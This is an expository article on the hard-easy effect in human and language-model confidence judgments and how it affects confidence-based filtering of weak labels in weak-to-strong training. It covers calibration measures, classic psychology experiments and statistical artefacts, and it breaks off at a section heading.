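# The hard-easy effect in human and model confidence, and what it does to confidence filtering

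## What the hard-easy effect is and why labels are filtered by confidence

The hard-easy effect is the tendency for confidence in one's own answers to be higher than accuracy on hard questions and lower than accuracy on easy ones. Psychologists described it in people in the 1970s, and language models show it too. It matters when people use confidence to decide which answers to keep. For example, a research team might want to train a larger model on a small language model's answers to several thousand multiple-choice questions. The team knows that some answers are wrong but has no answer key, so it keeps only those that the small model gave at least a 90% probability of being right. If the small model shows the hard-easy effect, the answers it rates at 90% will be right less than 90% of the time on hard questions and more than 90% of the time on easy ones.

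### The terms

A judge's *confidence* is the probability it gives that its answer is right. The judge may be a person or a model. It may state its confidence in words ("90% sure"), or the number may come from a measured signal, such as the probability a model assigned to the words of its answer. A *weak label* is a training label from a fallible source, such as a hurried person or a model smaller than the one being trained. The team's rule is a *confidence filter*, and its *coverage* is the share of items it keeps. A *confident error* is a wrong label that passes the filter.

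*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. A calibrated judge is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The *overconfidence score* is a coarser measure, equal to mean confidence minus the share of correct answers over a whole set of items. A negative score means underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions and found a mean confidence of 88% against 79% correct, a score of plus 9 points. Overconfidence on some items can cancel underconfidence on others, as it does in the hard-easy effect, so a score near zero does not prove calibration.

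*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of calibration. The simplest measure, which appears in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, is mean confidence on right answers minus mean confidence on wrong ones. A more common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, so it is 0.5 if confidence does no better than a coin flip and 1 if it separates right and wrong answers perfectly.

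A judge can have perfect calibration and no discrimination, or the reverse. In this constructed example, two judges give the same ten answers, six of them right, and differ only in their confidence.

| Answer | Correct? | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | right | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 | right | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 4 | right | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.85 |
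| 6 | right | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 7 | right | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Mean confidence | | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Overconfidence score | | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| AUROC | | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Judge A is perfectly calibrated: four of the five answers at 0.80 are right, and two of the five at 0.40. Yet a filter set at 0.80 keeps one wrong answer and loses two right ones, and no other threshold fully separates right answers from wrong ones either. Judge B is overconfident by 31 points, but a filter set at 0.90 keeps only B's six right answers. A filter set at 0.80 keeps all ten, so B's confidence values are useful only with a well-chosen threshold. B scores lower than A on the difference between mean confidence in right answers and in wrong ones, 0.10 against 0.17, because B's values fall within a narrow band. AUROC depends only on the order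 of the values, which is why people who assess filters tend to prefer it.

The limiting case is a judge who gives the same confidence every time. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe one who always answers 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, and so has perfect calibration but no discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also warns that the usual calibration statistic shows zero error for such a judge. Even in milder cases, confidence filtering discards many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5% by discarding uncertain answers also discarded 52% of the right ones. By their count, published AUROC values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and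 0.85, so 0.71 is low but not unusual.

### Confidence falls, but less steeply than accuracy

To state the hard-easy effect exactly, sort the items into *difficulty groups*, using evidence that does not come from the judgments under assessment. Write *a* for the share of right answers in a group and *c* for the mean confidence there. As items get harder, both fall. The effect is that *c* falls less steeply than *a*, and a straight line is enough to express it:

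c = α + βa, with β between 0 and 1.

When accuracy drops by 10 points from one group to the next, confidence drops by only 10β points. Subtracting *a* from both sides gives the overconfidence score of a group:

c − a = α − (1 − β)a.

The score is zero where confidence and accuracy cross, at

a* = α / (1 − β).

Judges are overconfident on groups of items where their accuracy is below a* and underconfident on groups where it is above a*. A given set of items may fall entirely on one side of a*. If accuracy is below a* on every group, the judge looks overconfident on all of them, and the effect shows only as overconfidence that shrinks as the items get easier.

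Michael and colleagues' test LifeEval provides numbers for this calculation. It gives a model a person's sex and minimum age and asks it to guess the age at death, then to state the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability. With a margin of one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, mean confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. The real probability therefore rose by 82.4 points and confidence by 46.3, which makes β about 0.56 and α about 0.29, and puts the crossing at roughly 66% correct. Any two points lie on some line, so this calculation is not evidence that the relation is straight between them. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) starts from 1977 experiments in which the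 crossing was near 75% for people answering general-knowledge questions.

In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, the psychologist Edgar Merkle defines the effect slightly differently, as a negative covariance between accuracy and the overconfidence score across tests, meaning that one tends to fall as the other rises. The two definitions agree because the covariance equals (β − 1) times the variance of *a*, where β is the slope of the regression line of confidence on accuracy, so it is negative exactly when β is below 1. Merkle argues that almost every realistic judge meets this condition, including good ones, so the mere presence of the effect reveals little about how a judge arrives at a number. That seems right, and it makes the effect awkward to measure. Someone running a filter is interested more narrowly in how far below 1 the slope lies for the judge and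 items in question.

Michael and colleagues favour the explanation that the slope is below 1 because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, and difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence.

### Why people filter

The team with the small model and the large one is doing *weak-to-strong training*. The idea comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, who wanted to use today's models to study how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those weak labels. They also trained the strong model on correct labels to set a ceiling. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, which is the strong student's gain over its weak supervisor divided by the distance from the supervisor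 to the ceiling. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, so it outperformed its supervisor but fell well short of the ceiling.

Part of the shortfall comes from the supervisor's wrong labels, which a strong student can learn to imitate. The risk grows with longer training. In the synthetic experiments of *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student eventually overfit to the weak model's systematic errors when fine-tuning was prolonged. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds in which the weak model's accuracy and calibration both limit the student.

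Even purely random errors do damage. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, work this out for a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Suppose the first answer of a pair is truly preferred with probability η. With clean labels, training drives the model's implied difference in reward towards the log-odds of η. If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped at random, the preference that the model sees is

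q = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η),

and training heads for the log-odds of q instead. Take η = 0.95 and flip one label in five. Then q is 0.77, and the target drops from about 2.9 to about 1.2. More data of the same kind does not help, since the target itself has moved. Weak labels are a harder case again because, as Burns and colleagues point out, their errors depend on the item. A small model goes wrong on the questions that are beyond it, and a student can learn that pattern.

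The obvious response is to remove the doubtful labels. *SemiScope* (2026), on classifiers for computer security, describes the confidence threshold as a trade between precision and coverage. With two possible labels, the more probable one always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 removes nothing, while 0.9 leaves a smaller set that is more accurate by an amount that depends on the judge. In one of the medical-imaging benchmarks of *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), a confidence filter kept about 51% of the images and raised the accuracy of the weak labels from 72.8% to 83.6%. The filter slightly hurt the trained model when 20 or fewer trusted labels were also available, and helped it when there were 50 or more.

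Confidence is also easy to obtain. A model already computes the probabilities of its own words when it produces a label, and stating a percentage takes only a few words more. Neither needs an answer key. Even a more elaborate score can require little extra computing. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) describes a small network that reads the weak model's internal activations and predicts whether a label is right. The network needs some correctly labelled data from a related source, but most of the computing goes to running the weak model, which the labels require anyway. Checking labels by hand is expensive by comparison, and may be impossible on the hardest questions.

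So researchers now routinely try confidence filtering. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tuned four established methods by hand as baselines for weak-to-strong training at Anthropic, and one of them was training on the confident weak labels. The best of the four recovered 0.23 of the gap on chat preference data. Teams of AI agents working on the same problem reached 0.97, although one of the agents' better methods gave no clear gain when the researchers tried it at production scale.

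### What a threshold might cost

A single threshold applies to every item, easy or hard, and two costs could follow from that. Both need testing.

The filter may lose the hard items. Confidence falls with difficulty, though less than accuracy does, so hard items reach 90% less often and the training set shifts towards questions that the weak model found easy. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) reports this shift for photographs of clouds. With a threshold of 0.95, the accepted labels were highly accurate, but they favoured visually distinctive skies over mixed ones and mostly added examples that the model already classified with confidence. *SeMi* (2025) describes the same problem, where the neglected examples include rare members of small classes. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured the shift in chess puzzles, which have independent difficulty ratings.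 Their trained score picked puzzles with lower ratings than either random selection or a filter on plain confidence did, so their result is more a warning about selecting for correctness in general than about confidence itself.

The hard-easy effect can also cause the filter to admit confident errors. If confidence on hard items is too high, some of their labels pass at 90% confidence with a much lower chance of being right. These errors are among the hard items that survive the filter, where the student has the fewest other labels to correct them.

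Confidence filtering trades off keeping hard items against removing wrong labels. If a judge's β is 0, its confidence doesn't vary with difficulty, so a threshold removes no more hard items than easy ones, and the hard labels that pass are wrong as often as hard labels in general. If β is 1 and there is no bias, the threshold removes most of the hard items and most of the errors with them. A judge with a marked hard-easy effect lies in between, keeping more hard items than its accuracy warrants and more wrong labels among them. How many hard items and wrong labels a given threshold keeps depends on how widely confidence varies within each difficulty group, which the line c = α + βa doesn't describe.

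An item's difficulty is how likely a judge is to get it wrong, while its stakes are how much harm a mistake would do. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. This definition doesn't depend on how hard the decisions are. An obscure trivia question is hard, but a wrong answer is harmless. Missing a request for help in poisoning somebody could be fatal, even though such requests are often easy to recognise. Some tasks are both hard and high-stakes, such as a person judging whether a million lines of code written by a model are safe to run, which is one of the cases that led Burns and colleagues to study weak supervision. A filter that drops such items leaves the student without guidance where mistakes do the most harm,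 and a filter that keeps them because of an inflated 90% confidence may teach the student the mistakes in their labels.

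## What to expect from human judges

People who said they were 90% sure of an answer were right only about 75% of the time in typical experiments, according to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980). When people said they were certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time, and they were willing to risk money on those judgments. A team that keeps human labels with at least 90% confidence might therefore find that about a quarter of the labels at the threshold are wrong. But these figures are averages, and accuracy at a stated 90% depends a good deal on how hard the questions are.

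### The original experiments

The best-known demonstration is *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* (1977), by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff. Their participants chose between two answers to a question, then gave the probability that their choice was right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a 1976 review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, had already described the results.

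Two of the tasks were so hard that people were practically guessing. In one, they judged whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a sketch, and got 53% right. In the other, they predicted from a stock's price chart whether the stock would be up or down three weeks later, and got 47% right. On both tasks, people were no more likely to be right when they stated high confidence. A little knowledge made confidence more informative. People who had studied ten correctly labelled samples of European and American handwriting then identified 71% of new samples, while people who had studied unlabelled samples got 51%. The first group's confidence was also much better calibrated.

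The hard-easy effect was clearest when the researchers gave general-knowledge questions to 50 graduate students in psychology. They divided the questions into easy and hard ones, and the students into those who knew most and those who knew least. Both groups were underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones. On the easy questions, the strongest students were clearly underconfident and the weakest only slightly so (85% right, with a mean confidence of 82%). On the hard questions, the weakest were clearly overconfident and the strongest only slightly so (69% right, 71% confidence). The weakest students' mean confidence on the hard questions was 68%, only three points below that of the strongest, although they knew far less.

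Across 16 experiments of this kind, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92% and mean confidence from 65% to 86%, with a correlation of 0.91 between them. People do notice difficulty, but they lower their confidence too little. The correlation is strong enough to assume that the lowest confidence roughly went with the lowest accuracy, and the highest with the highest. On that assumption, confidence rose 21 points as accuracy rose 49, which gives a slope β of about 0.43 and puts the crossing from overconfidence to underconfidence a little above 80% correct. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff put the best agreement between confidence and accuracy at about 80%, while Juslin and colleagues start from 75%. A rule of thumb for people choosing between two answers is therefore somewhere between 75% and 80%, but that range partly depends on the response scale. Nobody can state less than 50%, so when people are guessing,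 every answer above 50% adds to overconfidence and no lower answer can offset it.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested whether the effect came from picking easy and hard questions out of one long test after people had answered it. They made two separate tests of 50 questions and gave the hard one to 48 new people and the easy one to 45. The results matched those from the subsets. Stuart Oskamp's 1962 experiment is even stronger evidence on this point, because its difficulty groups didn't depend on the participants' answers at all. He asked undergraduates, trainees and experienced clinical psychologists to judge whether each of 200 personality-test profiles came from a psychiatric or a medical patient. A statistical rule had already sorted the profiles into hard, medium and easy ones, which it classified correctly 57%, 69% and 92% of the time. All three groups of judges were overconfident in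 general, but on the easy profiles they were right 87% of the time with a mean confidence of 83%.

Lichtenstein and colleagues also describe a 1960 experiment by Clarke that shows why checking a judge's calibration only on average can be misleading. Five listeners tried to recognise words through noise and rated their confidence. They looked well calibrated across all the words combined, but word by word they were overconfident about those that were hard to make out and underconfident about the clear ones.

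### Why confidence lags behind difficulty

Merkle found that almost any realistic judge shows the hard-easy effect, so the effect alone can't distinguish between the rival explanations. We have to compare what they predict when something other than difficulty changes, such as the feedback people get, the evidence they have, or how the questions were chosen.

Ferrell and McGoey (1980), in *A model of calibration for subjective probabilities*, start from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a faint signal from noise. In their model, each question produces a stronger or weaker feeling of knowing, which the judge turns into a number using a set of cut-offs. A feeling above the highest cut-off becomes "100%", one just below it "90%", and so on. Harder questions produce fewer strong feelings, so mean confidence falls even if the cut-offs stay fixed. But a strong feeling is also less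 trustworthy on harder questions, and fixed cut-offs don't adjust for that. The 0.91 correlation is therefore consistent with fixed cut-offs. Clarke's listeners fit the account fairly well. They had scored themselves on twelve practice tests, and seem to have found cut-offs that suited the whole mixture of words but were wrong for the hard and easy words within it. If the account is right, feedback on a new kind of item should shrink the hard-easy effect, because people can use it to adjust their cut-offs.

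A second account, by Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin, concerns the evidence behind the feeling. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, distinguishes the strength of evidence (how extreme it looks) from its weight (how reliable it is). A glowing letter of recommendation from somebody who barely knows the candidate has strength but little weight. People respond to strength far more than to weight.

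In a constructed example, one bag of balls is 60% red and 40% white, and another is 40% red and 60% white. Somebody draws from one of them, chosen at random, and puts each ball back before drawing the next. Each red ball multiplies the odds that it is the mostly red bag by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each white ball divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of red over white matters. Four red balls and one white give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. Ten red and seven white also have a surplus of three, so they give the same probability. Yet the first sample looks like much stronger evidence because it is 80% red, compared with 59% for the second. In experiments with samples of 5 and 17, Tversky and Griffin found that people were too confident when a small sample had an extreme proportion, and not confident enough when a large one had a moderate proportion.

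On this account, hard questions are often ones where people form a strong impression from little evidence. A study of students who had just interviewed each other for five minutes comes close to testing this directly. Each student predicted their own choices and their partner's in a series of games for money, in which they could cooperate or try to take advantage. They were about equally confident in both kinds of prediction (84% for themselves and 83% for their partner), but they were right 81% of the time about themselves and 68% of the time about their partner. Their evidence about a near stranger had less weight, but their confidence didn't reflect the difference. However, outside games of chance nobody has a separate measure of strength and weight, as Tversky more or less concedes, so the account can be fitted to many results after they are known.

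Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in 1994 that random error alone could produce the pattern. Suppose a judge has a sound sense of the odds but reports it with an error of ten points, up or down equally often. On questions the judge is bound to get right, the report should be 100%. An upward error leaves it at 100%, the top of the scale, and a downward one gives 90%, so mean confidence is 95%. On pure guesses the report should be 50%, the bottom of the scale, so the mean is 55%. The judge looks underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, even though the underlying sense of the odds is unbiased. Larger errors should produce a larger effect, so people whose reports vary more when a question is repeated should show more of it.

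In a review of theories of confidence, Harvey (1997) objects that people who treat overconfidence as this kind of regression effect are using the word for something different from what cognitive psychologists want to explain. The objection matters less when setting a threshold, because a wrong label rated at 90% confidence through a slip of the pen is as wrong as one rated at 90% out of conviction. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, because more careful questioning can reduce slips but does little to change convictions.

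Koriat and colleagues attributed overconfidence to people settling on an answer and then looking for evidence in its favour. If so, having them write down a reason against their answer should reduce overconfidence. It did, but only by about two points, and by one point when they wrote a reason for each side.

### The German cities experiment

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed the hard-easy effect mostly to the questions. Someone who doesn't know whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants will look for a cue, such as whether each city has a football team in the top division. Among large West German cities in 1988–89, when only one city of a pair had such a team, it was the larger in 91% of cases. According to the theory, people try their cues in order, from the most reliable down, and stop at the first that separates the two cities.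 (Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a team, so they would go on to the next cue.) They choose the city that the cue favours and state the cue's reliability as their confidence. If no cue helps, they guess and say 50%.

A person who has learned from experience how reliable each cue is will be well calibrated on pairs of cities drawn at random. But people write quiz questions to be difficult and sometimes to mislead, so the cues fail more often than in everyday life and the person will be overconfident.

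To test this, the researchers drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz about all 300 pairs. The same students answered 50 general-knowledge questions. A second experiment used 97 new students and 21 cities. After each block of questions, the students estimated how many they had got right.

| Questions | Share right | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score | Students' own estimate of share right |
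|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, first experiment | 52.9% | 66.7% | +13.8 | about 50% |
| Random city pairs, first experiment | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 | about 53% |
| General knowledge, second experiment | 56.2% | 71.6% | +15.4 | 52.0% |
| Random city pairs, second experiment | 75.3% | 78.1% | +2.8 | 63.5% |

Random sampling removed nearly all the overconfidence. In the first experiment, when students were 100% confident in an answer, they were right 72.4% of the time on the general-knowledge set and 90.8% of the time on the random pairs. The same students used the same scale for both sets, so a confidence threshold checked on one set of questions may be badly wrong for another.

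Random selection seems to have removed the average overconfidence but not the hard-easy effect. To show that the subject matter wasn't responsible for the result, the researchers picked out 50 of the 300 city questions that matched the harder general-knowledge questions in difficulty, and found that students were about as overconfident on those. Gigerenzer and colleagues take this as proof that selection is to blame, whatever the topic. The result is less reassuring for a confidence filter, because the students were calibrated over the whole random set but overconfident on the hard part of it. If the excess on those 50 questions was also about 14 points, the students must have been underconfident by about 4 points on the other 250 for the total to come out at −0.9. The researchers chose the 50 questions using the same answers they then assessed, which can inflate such a difference, but 80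 people answered every question, so luck can't account for much of it.

The theory also predicts, more boldly, that hard and easy sets sampled in the same way will show equal overconfidence. Evidence from other laboratories mostly supports this. When Gideon Keren varied how long people saw letters, they identified 63.5% in one condition and 77.2% in the other, but the overconfidence score was close to zero in both. David Ronis and Frank Yates found that people were less overconfident about the results of upcoming basketball games than about general knowledge, even though the games were harder to get right. This fits the theory, because nobody can select future games for being misleading. However, in another of Keren's tasks, which used rings with a gap like those in an eye test, people were considerably underconfident when the gap was large, and the theory has no explanation for that.

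The way items were selected probably causes a large part of the overconfidence in the classic experiments and a smaller part of the difference between hard and easy items. A team can avoid the overconfidence that comes from selection. If it sends its annotators a random sample of all its items, it has some reason to expect their average confidence to be close to their average accuracy. If it sends them only the items that a model got wrong, or that two earlier annotators disagreed about, it is selecting harder items, and the annotators will probably be overconfident.

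Averages also hide differences between individual judges. On the random pairs in the second experiment, 60 of the 97 students were overconfident and 37 were underconfident. On the general-knowledge questions, 92 were overconfident.

The Konstanz researchers also tried two simple remedies. In the first experiment, they warned half the students that people usually overestimate their knowledge, but this made no detectable difference to confidence. They also promised half the students a chance at a prize of 20 marks or a bottle of French champagne for the best performance. The prize did not change accuracy, but it raised overconfidence by an average of 3.6 points, mostly among students who hadn't been warned. Paying annotators a bonus for good work might have the same effect, especially if nobody explains that good work includes admitting doubt.

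### Estimating a score and estimating a rank

On the general-knowledge questions, students were overconfident in their individual answers but estimated their total score almost exactly (last column of the table). On the random pairs, their confidence in individual answers was about right, but they underestimated their total by about 9 questions out of 50. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain this by saying that people draw on different experience for the two judgments. They think about cities when asked "Is Bonn larger?" and about tests, which are usually tricky, when asked "How many did you get right?" In interviews, students who had marked answers as 100% certain said that they had been certain of each one, but that some were bound to be wrong, though they didn't know which.

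So an annotator's guess at their own error rate is separate information from their confidence on each label. A team could use it as a sign that something is wrong with a batch, though on the random pairs that would have been a false alarm. The team couldn't use it to decide which labels to drop.

Asking people how they compare with others gives different information from asking how well they did. Grieco and Hogarth, following Don Moore and Paul Healy, distinguish overestimation, thinking that one has done better than one has, from overplacement, ranking oneself too high among others. People tend to overestimate their skill on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, which is another form of the hard-easy effect. Placement can show the opposite pattern. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, found in two experiments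 with easy quizzes that people ranked themselves higher than a population of rational judges could.

People can underestimate their own scores and still rank themselves too high. Suppose everybody gets 9 out of 10 on a quiz. A participant who isn't sure how she did might guess 8 for herself and, because she knows even less about the others, 7 for them. She has then underestimated her score and placed herself above average. If the quiz is hard and everybody gets 2, she might guess 3 for herself and 4 for the others, which overestimates her score but ranks her too low. In the same way, an annotator working on hard material can believe that others would do better and still attach too high a probability to every label. A team that asked annotators to rank themselves would therefore not detect this overconfidence.

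### Questions that mislead nearly everyone

Rome is farther north than New York, but Gigerenzer and colleagues report that almost everyone thinks the opposite. Lichtenstein and colleagues give another example, whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, and warn that perfect calibration is impossible on such "deceptive" items. They add that an experiment that asks many people a few questions can be badly biased if it happens to include several deceptive ones.

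The theory of cues may explain why such errors are both confident and shared. People who grew up in the same country have learned much the same cues. Suppose that five annotators label 1,000 pairs of German cities in which exactly one city has a top football team, and that all five choose the city with the team. Each is right 910 times and states a confidence of 91%, so each is perfectly calibrated. But all five are wrong about the same 90 pairs. A confidence filter set at 90% keeps everything, including the 90 errors. A majority vote doesn't help, because all five always agree. If they had erred independently, the majority would have been wrong on only about 6 pairs in 1,000.

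The example is extreme, since real annotators use several cues and know different things. But it shows why agreement among confident people is weaker evidence than it seems, and why averaging their confidence doesn't fix this. It would help to have somebody reach the answer another way, such as by looking up the populations. These errors may also occur on items that nobody would call hard. People who answer "New York" don't feel that they are struggling, so they won't flag the question if a team asks them to mark difficult items.

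### Feedback and expertise

Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated judges. In the year from April 1967, forecasters at the United States Weather Bureau gave probabilities of rain at sites across the country. Their probabilities differed from the observed frequency of rain by an average of only 3 percentage points for the nearest of the three periods they covered, and 5 points for the most distant. The meteorologist Allan Murphy attributed this to their growing experience with probabilities and to the forecasts being part of their ordinary work. Forecasters predict the same kind of event again and again, and find out the next day whether it rained.

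Skill at calibration seems to depend more on the task than on the person. When two forecasters did the less familiar task of giving the probability that the next day's high temperature would fall within a certain range, their probabilities were too high at every level of confidence. Incentives also affect the probabilities people give. In a 1951 study, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City overstated the chance of rain across most of the probability scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect the forecasters were hedging, because the public forgives a false forecast of rain more readily than a missed one. Annotators who expect blame for missing a dangerous request, but not for a false alarm, have a similar reason to overstate the probability of danger.

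Feedback can help in the laboratory too. In a 1958 experiment, Joe and Pauline Adams had people judge whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and showed them after each session how often they had been right at each level of confidence. Over five sessions, their average miscalibration fell by 48%. Among six people who weren't shown these figures, it rose by 36%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 judgments, with full feedback after each. Their calibration improved considerably, almost all of it after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

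Oskamp trained one group of undergraduates to judge his patient profiles better and another to recognize how well they were judging them. Both groups became less overconfident, but only the first produced better labels. Students in the first group learned rules for telling the profiles apart and went from 67% to 73% correct, while their mean confidence stayed at 78%. Students in the second group saw their own calibration figures and lowered their confidence from 78% to 74%, but stayed at 68% correct.

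There is also a theoretical reason to care about feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a perfectly coherent judge, one who updates every belief by the rules of probability, should always expect to be calibrated if they learn the outcome of each case before assessing the next. Without those outcomes, the judge should expect this only under further conditions. A team without an answer key can't give its annotators this feedback, so the first result doesn't apply to them.

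Still, feedback doesn't fully explain good calibration. Before President Nixon's visits to China and Russia in 1972, 150 Israeli students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. They had no training or expertise in foreign affairs, yet their probabilities were remarkably close to the observed frequencies. Lichtenstein and colleagues had no explanation beyond asking whether Israelis were unusually good at this. The account by Gigerenzer and colleagues suggests a more ordinary possibility, that nobody could have selected the questions for being misleading because nobody yet knew the answers.

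People who know a subject well are not always better calibrated in it. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students 50 questions on psychology and 50 on general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both, and they were no better calibrated in their own field. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compares experts with other people in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident in general and more confident in their right answers. But when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the non-experts, and their confidence was little better at separating more likely cases from less likely ones. Employing experts should therefore reduce the number of wrong labels, but filtering by their confidence may find the remaining errors no better than it would with non-experts.

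## How to measure the effect without creating it

Part of the hard-easy effect in published studies comes from how researchers analysed the answers. Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies that used two-choice general-knowledge questions. In the studies from their own laboratory, which used randomly drawn questions, the overconfidence score fell by 6.3 points for every 10 points that accuracy rose. After they corrected for two statistical problems, it fell by only 2 points, which could have been chance. They concluded that these data contain little evidence of a bias in how people think, and that the field, themselves included, had been guilty of "naive empiricism" by taking the pattern in the data at face value.

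A team checking a confidence filter can easily repeat the mistake. It typically takes a few hundred labels with trusted answers, sorts them into easy and hard, and compares confidence with accuracy in each group. If the team does this carelessly, a perfectly calibrated judge can appear to have a strong hard-easy effect.

### Overconfidence contains accuracy

The usual analysis plots the overconfidence score, c − a, against accuracy, a. Because *a* is in both, a lucky run of right answers raises accuracy and lowers the score at the same time. This produces the negative covariance described earlier:

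cov(c − a, a) = cov(c, a) − var(a) = (β − 1) var(a).

This would be harmless if tests measured accuracy exactly, since β would then describe the judge. But measured accuracy is true accuracy plus luck. Luck that has nothing to do with confidence adds to var(a) and leaves cov(c, a) alone, so it lowers the slope:

measured β = true β × variance of true accuracy / (variance of true accuracy + variance of luck).

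On a 50-question test with a true accuracy of 75%, measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 50), or about 6 points. If true accuracy across several such tests also has a standard deviation of 6 points, half the variance in measured accuracy comes from chance, and a judge with a true β of 1 appears to have a β of 0.5.

Luck affects mean confidence much less than it affects accuracy, because mean confidence doesn't depend on which answers turned out right. When Juslin and colleagues plotted overconfidence against mean confidence instead of accuracy, the slope was no longer reliably different from zero. Overconfidence stayed near zero for random samples of questions and near 9 points for the others, however confident people were on average. So the same studies show a strong effect when plotted against accuracy and none when plotted against mean confidence.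 A filter sorts labels by confidence, so the plot against mean confidence is closer to what determines the filter's overall accuracy. But that plot can't show whether labels that pass at 90% are worse on hard items than on easy ones.

Merkle extended the argument by proving that even a judge who states the exact probability of being right on every question will show the effect across tests. Call that probability *t*, and suppose it is spread evenly between 50% and 100% and every test draws its questions from the same pool. In Merkle's model, the variance of accuracy across tests is proportional to the average of t(1 − t), which comes from luck, plus the variance of *t*, which also makes confidence vary. Here the two terms are 0.167 and 0.021, so this judge's measured β is 0.021 / 0.188, or 0.11. Longer tests don't change β, because they shrink both terms by the same factor.

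But these tests differ only in which questions they happen to contain. When some tests really are harder than others, luck makes up less of the variance, and longer tests reduce its share further. A large effect across groups that really differ in difficulty therefore needs an explanation other than luck.

### Sorting items by the answers being scored

Luck distorts the results more when a team uses the same answers to decide which items are hard and to measure accuracy on them. In this constructed example, five annotators label 1,000 items. Each annotator has a 75% chance of being right on every item, independently of the others, and always states 75% confidence, so no item is harder than any other. The team calls an item easy if all five got it right, medium if four did, and hard if three or fewer did. The table shows the expected results, first for the answers used for sorting and then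 for answers from five new annotators of the same kind.

| Group | Items | Share right, same answers | Overconfidence score | Share right, new answers | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 237 | 100% | −25 | 75% | 0 |
| Medium | 396 | 80% | −5 | 75% | 0 |
| Hard | 367 | 53% | +22 | 75% | 0 |

The "hard" items had low accuracy only by chance, and with new answers their accuracy returns to the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If the items had really differed in difficulty, sorting them this way would have exaggerated the differences. The problem gets worse with fewer judges per item. It was small for the German city questions, which 80 people had answered, but it would be severe for a team with one or two labels per item.

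Sorting people by their own scores has the same result. Psychologists have long reported that the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. The University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* (2026) describes Chris Dawson and David de Meza's reanalysis of data from thousands of participants. Somebody with a very low score has often been unlucky with the questions, so their estimate looks too high. After allowing for randomness in both the scores and the estimates, Dawson and de Meza found that the most able people tended to be the most overconfident. However, *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue* (2023) maintains that other researchers have repeatedly refuted the claim that statistical artefacts fully explain the pattern.

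The mistake also turns up in research on whether overconfidence is useful. Highly overconfident children had seemed to maintain their performance better than others during a memory task. *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?* replicated the result, then traced it to how participants were selected and regression to the mean. A team that wants to know whether its weakest annotators are also its most overconfident should rank them on one batch of labels and measure their overconfidence on another.

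### The ends of the scale

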